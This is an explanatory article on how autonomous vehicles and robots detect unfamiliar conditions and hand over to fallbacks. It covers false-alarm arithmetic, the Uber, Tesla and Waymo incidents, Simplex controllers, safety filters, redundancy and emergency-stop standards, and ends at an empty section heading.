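An out-of-distribution detector takes in the numbers that a network computes internally for an image, called features, and gives a score for how far they lie from those of the training images. For a single feature *x*, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* in the training data, the score could be

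*D* = |*x* − *μ*| / *σ*

Real detectors combine hundreds of features and allow for correlations between them. Developers then choose a threshold above which an image counts as unfamiliar.

In 2018, Liang, Li and Srikant tested ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar images, on small photographs. With both set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4.3% of unfamiliar ones and a check based on the model's confidence missed 34.7%. Street scenes are harder. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark, a confidence check that caught 95% of the pixels belonging to unfamiliar objects also flagged about 72% of the ordinary pixels. Newer detectors have cut that false-alarm rate to a few per cent. These are rates per photograph or per pixel, on objects the researchers chose, so an engineer cannot convert them into alarms per hour of driving.

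Even a perfect detector of this kind would measure novelty, not danger. It would flag a harmless bus with an unfamiliar advertisement but miss floodwater that looks like an ordinary wet road and can sweep a car away.

### Checking the operational design domain

A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) uses the car's position, the map, the time, the speed and the weather to determine whether the car is inside its limits. Unlike the other monitors, it can work before anything goes wrong with the sensors. For example, a robotaxi company can keep its cars away from a district where the weather service forecasts fog.

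The check can fail if its data don't reflect conditions where the car is. A weather station at the airport may record light rain while an underpass across town is filling with water. The check can also fail if the ODD omits a relevant condition. If the ODD limits rainfall but not standing water, a car can be in a flood while still within its ODD.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 minute of driving in 1,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 95% of those minutes but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 minutes there are 100 hazardous ones, of which it catches 95. There are also 99,900 ordinary minutes, of which it flags 999. So only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are real. As a formula:

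P(hazard | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

The monitor is accurate by most standards, but its alarms are mostly false because ordinary minutes are far more common than hazardous ones. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary minutes.

If every alarm triggers a stop, a robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day will make nearly ten needless stops a day and about one necessary stop. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would make about 9,600 needless stops a day. Any of them could cause a rear-end collision, block an ambulance or leave a passenger beside a fast road. If a person supervises the car and hears ten false warnings for every real one, they may stop looking up when a warning sounds.

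Even with about 10.5 false alarms for each real one, it makes sense for the car to stop at every alarm if a justified stop prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. This is probably the case on an empty side street but may not be on a motorway, which is one reason to respond to a weak alarm with something milder, such as slowing down.

Engineers can change the odds by combining monitors. The table assumes two monitors like the one above, whose errors are unrelated.

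| The car raises an alarm if | Hazardous minutes caught | Ordinary minutes flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor does | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| Either of two does | 99.75% | 1.99% | 5% |
| Both do | 90.25% | 0.01% | 90% |

The true figure for the last row would be worse than the one shown, because low sun that confuses one camera monitor is likely to confuse the other. Waiting for a second monitor, or for a second reading from the same one, also takes time.

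If 1 minute in 20 is hazardous during a violent storm, 83% of the same monitor's alarms are real. A car with weather information could therefore reasonably respond more strongly to an alarm in a storm than on a dry afternoon.

### Uber in Tempe: a delay to avoid false alarms

The 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg shows how dangerous waiting can be. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

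The system repeatedly reclassified her and recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, it classified her as a bicycle and never as a pedestrian, although Molloy and McDermid describe this as the moment it identified a pedestrian.

The car still did not brake. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software could check the hazard and look for another path, and the human operator could take over. The operator had been looking at a phone. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The car sounded a warning and began to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

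A rough calculation shows how much that second mattered. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and moving at about 19 metres per second. If its brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act and then slowed it by 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 43 km/h. She might still have died, but the impact would have had less than half the energy.

Uber's engineers added a one-second delay for checking hazards because a test car that brakes hard at every false alarm is also dangerous. The delay was the same length however close the hazard was. A second of checking leaves enough time to brake at 100 metres, but at 22 metres it used up nearly all the time left. The delay also relied on an operator who was not watching, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber later removed the delay.

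### Tesla: alerts that came too late or not at all

In Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system, the driver is always the fallback. A monitor therefore has to detect that the system can no longer see and warn the driver early enough for them to respond.

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced a monitor that US officials call the degradation detection system. The US road safety agency NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

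NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, having by then identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD in the crashes reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes from Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

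The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and both the original and updated versions of Tesla's monitor. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

An alert just before a crash is of little use. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres per second, so a driver who needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake will travel 56 metres in that time. The monitor's own delays add to that distance. In *NHTSA's Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks Tesla for each interval separately: from when fog or glare comes into view until the system recognises it, from then until the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages.

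Tesla has acknowledged limits in the original monitor without accepting that they amount to a defect. It began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and the estimate implies that it would have made no difference in the other six.

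Nine crashes cannot give a detection rate, because nobody has counted how often the monitor warned a driver in time. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a new capability, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this means working from the camera's raw readings, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not restore contrast that fog removes before the light reaches the lens.

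Tesla's public statements about the driver's role are inconsistent. The company states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA contrasts this with social media posts, including one in which chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether each claim matches what the system can do. It suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

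Much of the letter concerns the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct and false alarms, and of correct and false all-clears, for two versions of the monitor. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more hazards. Another question is why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A silent yellow message makes false alarms less of a nuisance, but a driver who has looked away may miss a real one.

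Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and the letter is the latest published step in the case. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Such an analysis is not a finding that a defect exists.

### Waymo: the car detected the water and drove on

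A monitor can also detect a hazard without preventing an accident. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood washed the car into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

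Slowing down is the right response to a puddle because it reduces spray and the risk of skimming over the water, but it does little against a flood. A car that weighs 2,000 kilograms and has a floor area of 8 square metres floats once the water rises about 25 centimetres above its underside, whatever its speed, and a current can push it sideways before that.

Waymo's report leaves the field for the cause blank. One plausible explanation is the false-alarm problem. Most water on roads is shallow, its depth is hard to measure from above, and a car that stopped on a fast road for every large puddle would create a different hazard. Whatever the cause, better detection alone would not have saved this car, because the software needed a rule to stop or take another route when it was unsure of the depth.

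Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the accident and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, but it did not correct the faulty response. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, records that the final remedy was still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

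The restriction failed within weeks. On 20 May a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and a Waymo car got stuck. The National Weather Service had not yet issued any flood alert. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the company's other internal triggers had not taken effect either. Waymo told the local newspaper that these alerts are only one of its inputs. It did not answer when the paper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

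One passenger's trip that day suggests the cars' own detection was unreliable too. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, describes three incidents in the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, and an agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for five to ten minutes before it got out by itself. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through. This is one person's account, and Waymo said only one vehicle in the city needed recovery. Still, driving in at normal speed is worse than what happened in San Antonio, where the car slowed down.

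Waymo suspended its Atlanta service and continued to work on software for flooded roads (Claims Journal, *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods*, 2026). In San Antonio, it had soon resumed driving without customers (Transport Topics, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, 2026), but it did not carry passengers again until September. By then it had updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, and had made its weather alerts react faster (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026).

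The article gives no test results and does not identify these updates as the final remedy for the recall. The route change matters most because it addresses what the car does after it detects the water. Waymo also still takes its cars off the road as a blunter safeguard. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that it did so across the San Francisco Bay Area in November.

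## What should take over when the AI can no longer be trusted?

The most drastic response to a warning is to withdraw the whole fleet, as Waymo does in storms. A vehicle already on the road when conditions worsen can respond more mildly by slowing down, keeping a larger gap, avoiding its riskiest manoeuvres, or handing control to a simpler system. These milder responses work only while the vehicle still has some reliable information about its surroundings.

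### Driving no faster than the vehicle can see

A vehicle must be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. If it travels at speed *v*, its brakes take effect after a delay *t*, and it then slows at a rate *b*, its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b*

Solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed for a given clear distance:

*v* = *b* (√(*t*² + 2*d*/*b*) − *t*)

With 60 metres of clear view, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h). The vehicle covers 10 metres during the delay and 50 metres while braking. If snow reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the highest safe speed falls to about 14.5 m/s. Halving the braking lowers the safe speed by only about a quarter because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

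| Clear view | Braking at 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² (snow) | 1 m/s² (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 72 km/h | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 30 m | 49 km/h | 36 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 15 m | 33 km/h | 25 km/h | 18 km/h |

The rule assumes the obstacle is stationary. If a car is coming the other way at the same speed and brakes equally hard, each car has only half the distance to stop, so 60 metres of clear view allows 49 km/h instead of 72. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car has only 15 metres to stop, however clear the air is.

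"Clear view" here means the distance at which the system reliably detects the objects it must stop for, which can be much shorter than the visibility in a weather report. In one scenario in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a parked vehicle partly hid a stop sign, and a group of perception models became confident about the sign only within 13.55 metres. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels about half that distance during a half-second delay before braking. To stop in the remaining distance, it would have to brake at about 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually achieve even on dry asphalt.

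### Larger gaps and fewer risky actions

A vehicle following another needs a gap equal to its own stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. If both travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², the gap need only be the 10 metres the follower covers in the half-second before it starts braking. If the follower can brake at only 2 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are worse, the gap must be 60 metres.

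Developers often fix such values in advance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLM-CASE* that values cautious enough for ice make a car needlessly slow on dry asphalt, while values chosen for asphalt are unsafe on ice. A car can estimate grip from wheel slip, but only once it is already on the slippery surface.

The alternative uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and answers in text. Every two seconds, it labels the road as dry, wet or snowy and classifies the weather, time of day and lighting. Software converts these labels into estimates of grip and visibility, which set limits on speed, gap, braking and steering. A separate controller sets the car's movements within those limits 20 times a second.

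The limits on braking and steering have to be linked, because both use the same tyre grip. Suppose a snowy road allows a total acceleration of 2.9 m/s² in any direction. A car taking a bend with a 100-metre radius at 15 m/s uses 2.25 m/s² to turn, which leaves only about 1.8 m/s² for braking, so it should slow down before the bend.

The system completed every trial in a driving simulator and did better than two other controllers. But the simulator contained only the kinds of weather and road surface that the model had learned to label. Black ice can look like a wet road, and if the model mislabeled it, the car would be given the wrong limits.

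A car can also avoid the manoeuvres that depend most on the impaired ability, such as overtaking or turning across oncoming traffic. A warehouse robot might keep moving but not lift loads over people. Brettin and colleagues describe two ways of organising such restrictions. Colwell and colleagues proposed a restricted operational domain in 2018, in which a vehicle with a damaged subsystem may operate only in the part of its operational design domain (ODD) that it can still handle. Koopman and colleagues instead divide the ODD in advance into many small ones, so that an icy road, for example, has its own slower driving style.

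The stopping rule can set such a restriction. If a fault cuts a car's detection range from 100 metres to 40, its highest safe speed is 16 m/s (58 km/h), assuming it brakes at 4 m/s². It may finish its trip on city streets with a 50 km/h limit, but must avoid roads where traffic moves at 80 km/h.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Slowing down does not help if the AI gives dangerous commands. Engineers can protect against this with runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verifiable component monitors a complex one and intervenes when necessary. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered.

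*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture with three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller can do less, perhaps only slow down and stop, but engineers can analyse its behaviour mathematically. A safety monitor selects which controller runs the machine.

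The monitor predicts the machine's state shortly after the neural network's command and checks whether the safe controller could still recover from there. If it could, the monitor allows the command; otherwise, it switches to the safe controller. This check does not require the monitor to evaluate whether the command is a good one. Engineers call the set of states from which a controller can bring the machine back to stability that controller's region of attraction.

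For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the stopping rule gives the edge of the recoverable region. At 15 m/s, with the same delay and braking of 4 m/s², the car needs 35.6 metres to stop. If the monitor switches to the safe controller 40 metres from the obstacle, the car stops in time. If it switches at 30 metres, less than half a second after the last safe moment, the car hits the obstacle at 24 km/h even though the safe controller works perfectly.

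Nesti and colleagues applied the idea to a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. They combined its two angles and two rotation speeds into a single index, which is 0 in perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region they considered recoverable. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network only when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching between the controllers.

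How far ahead the monitor must look depends on how well its model matches the real machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled robot designed for tasks such as delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers introduced faults. Looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs of an idealised simulation, but not on the real robot.

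| Monitor looks ahead | Largest deviation from the path | Setups that stayed within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4–11.4 m | 0 of 9 |
| 0.25 s | 1.3–2.3 m | 0 of 9 |
| 0.5 s | up to 1.11 m | 7 of 9 |
| 0.75 s | 0.42–0.68 m | 9 of 9 |

The nine setups combined three arrangements of safe controllers with three curves. The simulation left out effects such as wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond, so the real robot was often beyond recovery by the time the monitor switched. The researchers found a sufficient look-ahead by trial, so their mathematical proof alone did not establish safety on the real robot.

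A monitor that looks further ahead intervenes earlier, sometimes when the AI would have corrected itself. This caused little disruption in a test of only three runs, in which a neural network trained to imitate human driving drove the robot along an outdoor route. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

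Interventions can have much greater downsides when the safe controller knows less than the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, uses a simple lidar program that is mathematically guaranteed to detect an obstacle of a given height within a given distance. The researchers use that distance to calculate a top speed at which the car can always stop. When they made the main AI miss an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten simulated runs without the safety layer and stopped every time with it.

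When the obstacle was in the next lane, an earlier version of the safety layer braked needlessly, and the car finished only one of ten routes. With a new version that also used the lane markings detected by the main AI, it finished seven. The new version is somewhat riskier if the AI misreads the lanes and misses an obstacle at the same time. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary, so it does not cover a person crossing the road.

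### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and changes a command only if it would break a safety limit. It then picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI requested. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In a simple version, the filter permits a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

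where *γ* is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, so *h* is the distance minus 0.5, and *γ* is 1 per second. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at no more than *h* metres per second. Suppose the AI commands 1.5 m/s. At a distance of 2.5 metres the limit is 2 m/s, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 1.5 metres it cuts the speed to 1 m/s, and at 0.5 metres the robot must stop. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s, the limit at 1.5 metres falls to 0.2 m/s, and at distances below 1.3 metres the robot must back away.

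This example assumes that the robot can change speed at once. A heavy vehicle needs a version of *h* that includes its braking distance.

*Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of filter on four-legged and humanoid robots among moving obstacles. One stage plans a safe path a short way ahead, and a faster stage corrects each speed command. The robot calculates *h* from a map it builds with its own sensors, so the filter can protect only against obstacles on that map.

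The researchers tested three ways of making the map while a ball rolled through the scene. A map based only on the latest sensor readings contained 11% of the occupied area. A map made with a standard method that builds up confidence over time contained 25%, and one made with their own method contained 98%. The formula would be the same with any of these maps, but with the first two the robot could walk into something missing from the filter's map.

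This dependence on perception may explain why filters work well for limits on things a machine can measure directly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports many flights in which a filter kept a modified F-16 fighter within limits on g-force, altitude and location. An aircraft can measure all three without recognising anything around it. The paper leaves avoiding other aircraft to future work. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot that avoided a pedestrian and a small drone that avoided five moving obstacles, but it presents the drone flight as a demonstration, not as statistical evidence.

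Filters have other weaknesses. Jäger and colleagues note that small changes near a limit can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors. Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, for example when people approach a robot from both ends of a narrow corridor. A filter can also prevent the robot from doing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), one filter kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

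### Spare power, brakes, steering and computers

A safe controller needs hardware that still works, so driverless cars typically have two ways to brake, steering that survives the loss of one motor or winding, a second power supply and a second computer. The car can do only as much as the weakest of these allows. A spare computer is useless if it draws power from the battery that has just failed, and two computers running the same software will make the same mistake.

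How much backup a car needs depends on what it must do after a failure. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes between a car that must keep driving at reduced ability and one that only has to complete a minimal risk maneuver (MRM). Stopping from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 10 seconds. Driving to an exit 2 kilometres away at 15 m/s takes more than two minutes, and the backup must steer and detect other traffic throughout. The stopping place therefore determines how large a battery and how many sensors the backup needs.

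The position of the working sensors matters as well as their number. A car that loses the sensors on its right side may still have enough to stop in its lane, but not enough to cross to a shoulder on the right. Ferreira and Fallahi therefore check each direction separately and reject a design that has enough sensing overall but too little on one side.

They then searched for cheaper designs that still passed every safety check. Simply removing parts rarely worked, while moving sensors or merging functions produced more acceptable designs. The best one cut lifetime cost by 5.55%. The vehicle and its costs were invented, so these results illustrate the method and do not show that any real car has unnecessary parts.

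### Why the backup can fail in the same fog

Spare hardware and a verified controller give little protection if they rely on the same sensors as the AI. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 35.6 metres to stop, and fog has cut its lidar's detection range to 25 metres. If a woman is standing in the road 30 metres ahead, the AI and any backup that relies on that lidar would both detect her too late to stop.

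The AI does not detect her. The safety monitor checks whether the safe controller could still stop in time, but it uses the same lidar data, which shows an empty road, so it leaves the AI in control. At 25 metres the lidar detects her, and the monitor immediately switches to the safe controller. The car still hits her at about 33 km/h, even though every component has followed its rules.

One weakness of the wheeled rover that Nesti and colleagues built is that its neural network and its safe controller both use distances from the same lidar. The safe controller lowers the rover's speed limit as obstacles get closer and finally stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover in an indoor corridor, it ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In thick fog, both controllers might have missed the box. Bansal and colleagues likewise assume that no sensor fails, and they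 ran their driving simulations in clear daylight.

One remedy is to treat everything beyond the detection range as possibly occupied. In the example, 25 metres of clear view limits the car to 12.3 m/s (44 km/h), so it should have slowed down before the woman came into range. This works only if the car can measure its detection range, which is difficult in fog.

A second remedy is to give the backup a different kind of sensor, such as radar, though wet snow can cover that too. A third is to plan the stop while the car's sensors still work. Brettin and colleagues describe such a method for remotely driven vehicles, which keep a free corridor ahead that is long enough to brake in if the connection fails. A car that suddenly lost its sensors could similarly follow a stored path, but it could not react to someone who stepped into that path afterwards.

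### Driving only where the vehicle can still stop by itself

Many companies use remote assistance when a vehicle reaches something it cannot handle, such as a construction site. Brettin and colleagues argue that this can leave the vehicle without any fallback. The vehicle asks for help because the site is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of its automated driving system. If the connection then fails, the remote operator cannot stop the vehicle, and a system that was not designed for those surroundings has to carry out the minimal risk maneuver (MRM).

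One proposal is to define a separate operational design domain (ODD) for remote operation. Whether a person drives the vehicle remotely or only advises it, the vehicle could go only where it can still complete a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) without a connection. A dedicated onboard system would perform the maneuver. Safety would then no longer depend on a mobile connection, which no manufacturer can guarantee, although network quality would still affect convenience.

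One example is a motorway with an 80 km/h limit. The automated system can drive there in dry weather. In rain, a remote operator takes over, because the dedicated system can still stop the vehicle safely. Neither system can handle snow, so an authority might allow the service in summer, when snow is very unlikely, and refuse permission in winter.

Brettin and colleagues do not estimate how much service would be lost, but it could be a lot. If an authority banned the vehicles from December to February, the operator would lose a quarter of the year even if snow fell on only ten days. Granting permission based on daily forecasts would recover some of that time, but vehicles could be caught in sudden weather that the forecast missed. Vehicles would also have to avoid any construction site where the dedicated system could not stop them safely, which removes one of the main reasons for having remote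 operators. The proposal allows for possible exceptions, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

The proposal also shifts the hard technical problem to the dedicated system, which must work in rain or among roadworks that the main system cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the dedicated system would count as Level 4 automation, since no driver can take over from it. Its task is much narrower, because it only has to stop the vehicle, but they have not built or tested one. One of the four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars.

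Official documents differ on what should perform the minimal risk maneuver (MRM). ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on MRMs, states that the MRM is a function of the automated driving system, not of a dedicated system. BSI's guidance on remote operation requires the vehicle to be able to complete an MRM by itself when the connection fails, and warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. Germany's 2025 regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires an MRM function but does not specify in detail how it must work.

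## Which emergency stop is safest for a robot?

A backup controller helps only while the robot has reliable information to act on. When it has none, or when a person notices a danger the software has missed, the robot has to stop. Cutting the power is usually safest for a machine that stays put without it, such as a robot arm with brakes. Normally, a walking robot should lower itself first and a drone should land. But these gentler stops need working motors, sensors and software, any of which may have failed.

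### The three stop categories

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* traces the stop categories to the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 and an American standard, NFPA 79.

| Stop category | First step | Second step | Power at standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safety circuit cuts the power at once | The machine coasts, or mechanical brakes stop it | Off |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under control | The safety circuit cuts the power | Off |
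| 2 | The motors brake the machine under control | The motors hold it in position | On |

A machine can sometimes stop sooner if its motors slow it before the power is cut. Suppose an arm's gripper is moving at 2 m/s. In a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, mechanical brakes that decelerate the gripper at 5 m/s² stop it in 0.4 seconds and 0.4 metres. In a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the arm has stopped, motors that decelerate it at 10 m/s² stop it in 0.2 seconds and 0.2 metres. The category 0 stop would be faster for an arm with strong brakes and weak motors.

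A category 1 stop also needs protection against a controller that fails to brake. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, by the electric drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE, matches this category to a drive function called SS1-t. The "t" stands for time, because the drive removes the motors' torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped. A long delay gives a heavy arm time to brake, but it also lets a faulty controller keep the arm moving for longer.

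An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1 but not category 2, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a fault could set the machine moving again while somebody is reaching into it. However, the Canadian standard CSA C22.2 No. 301 permits category 2 for emergency stops, according to *Stop Categories*, an article on machine safety.

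### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person starts an emergency stop with a single action, usually by hitting a red button. A protective stop starts automatically, for example when a laser scanner detects someone's leg or a worker opens a gate in the fence.

Protective stops and emergency stops can use the same categories. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of a manual for ABB's robot controllers, lists category 0 or 1 for each. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robot arms, also allowed category 2 for an additional protective stop, as long as the safety system monitored the stationary arm and cut the power if it moved. After a category 2 stop, the arm can resume work quickly once the worker steps back. After an emergency stop, somebody has to reset the button and then restart the machine separately.

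The emergency stop is a poor primary safeguard because a person has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes two seconds, a gripper moving at 2 m/s travels 4 metres before the stop begins. This is why ISO 12100 treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and scanners.

Some humanoid robots have lacked a simple emergency stop. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade show in 2025 that the industry did not have "that easy big red button e-stop capability" (Tech Briefs, 2025). Agility has since partnered with FORT Robotics, a maker of safety controls, to offer a handheld pendant that lets a person stop its newest robot, Digit 5 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

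A wireless pendant stays within the person's reach, but it depends on a radio link. The pendant usually sends a regular signal, and the robot stops if the signal ceases. A dead battery therefore stops the robot instead of leaving the person with a button that doesn't work. Radio interference can also stop the robot, which matters more if each stop makes it sit down in an aisle.

### Keeping the stop circuit separate from the AI

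If a neural network could delay or overrule the emergency stop, one error could both cause the danger and disable the protection. Engineers therefore keep the network out of the stop circuits. Pressing a typical button opens two contacts, each in its own circuit, and opening either circuit is enough to make the drives remove torque from the motors. A broken wire also opens a circuit, so it stops the motors in the same way. If only one circuit opens, the safety controller detects the mismatch and prevents a restart.

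ISO 13849-1 rates such a safety function by its performance level, from *a* to *e*. At level *d*, the second strictest, the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The standard also defines structure categories, which are unrelated to stop categories. ABB's stop inputs have structure category 3, so a single fault must not disable the function.

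Even a low hourly failure rate can matter in a large fleet. If 500 robots each work 20 hours a day, they accumulate 3.65 million hours a year. At the upper limit of level *d*, their stop functions would fail dangerously three to four times a year. Such a failure harms somebody only if they need the stop before anyone discovers the fault.

The rating covers only the parts in the safety function. A level *d* circuit will reliably cut the power when it receives a signal, but if an AI model has to recognise the person first, the circuit cannot make up for a missed detection. Walking robots are harder to stop safely because sitting down requires a controller that can manage balance, while switching off the motors does not. Developers have to either build and verify a simpler controller for sitting down or rely on the one they were trying to exclude from the emergency stop.

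### How far away must the sensor detect a person?

A protective stop works only if the machine comes to rest before the person reaches it. The standard for this calculation is ISO 13855, whose current edition dates from 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

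*S* = *KT* + *D*ᴅs + *Z*

*S* is the separation distance, *K* the person's approach speed, and *T* the total time from detection to standstill. *D*ᴅs allows for how far a person can reach past the detection zone. *Z* covers other effects, such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with use.

For a person walking towards an arm, *K* is 1.6 m/s. If the scanner and safety controller take 0.1 seconds to respond and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, *T* is 0.5 seconds and *KT* is 0.8 metres. Allowing, say, 0.85 metres for reach and 0.1 metres for sensor error, the scanner must detect the person at least 1.75 metres away. The 2010 edition combined the allowances into a single term, which does not affect the 0.8 metres.

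Designers who measure the stopping time must use the longest of ten measurements. For hands and arms, *K* is 2 m/s, which would give a distance of 1 metre here. Because that distance exceeds half a metre, the standard lets designers use 1.6 m/s instead.

A mobile robot also moves towards the person while it stops. The 2024 edition added a calculation for this, with an extra distance:

*S*ᴍ = *v*₀*T* − ½*dt*ᴍ² + ½*at*ꜱ²

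Here *v*₀ is the robot's speed, *d* its braking deceleration, *t*ᴍ the braking time, *a* its possible acceleration before it brakes and *t*ꜱ the response time of the safety system. If a robot moves at a steady 1 m/s, responds in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, the extra distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres. The basic separation therefore grows from 0.8 to 1.1 metres.

These approach speeds suit factories better than homes. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in the same half-second. The 2024 draft of the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, tells designers to consider whether such figures apply to elderly people and children. The formula also assumes that the danger ends once the machine stops, which is not true if a robot then falls over.

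### When cutting the power adds harm

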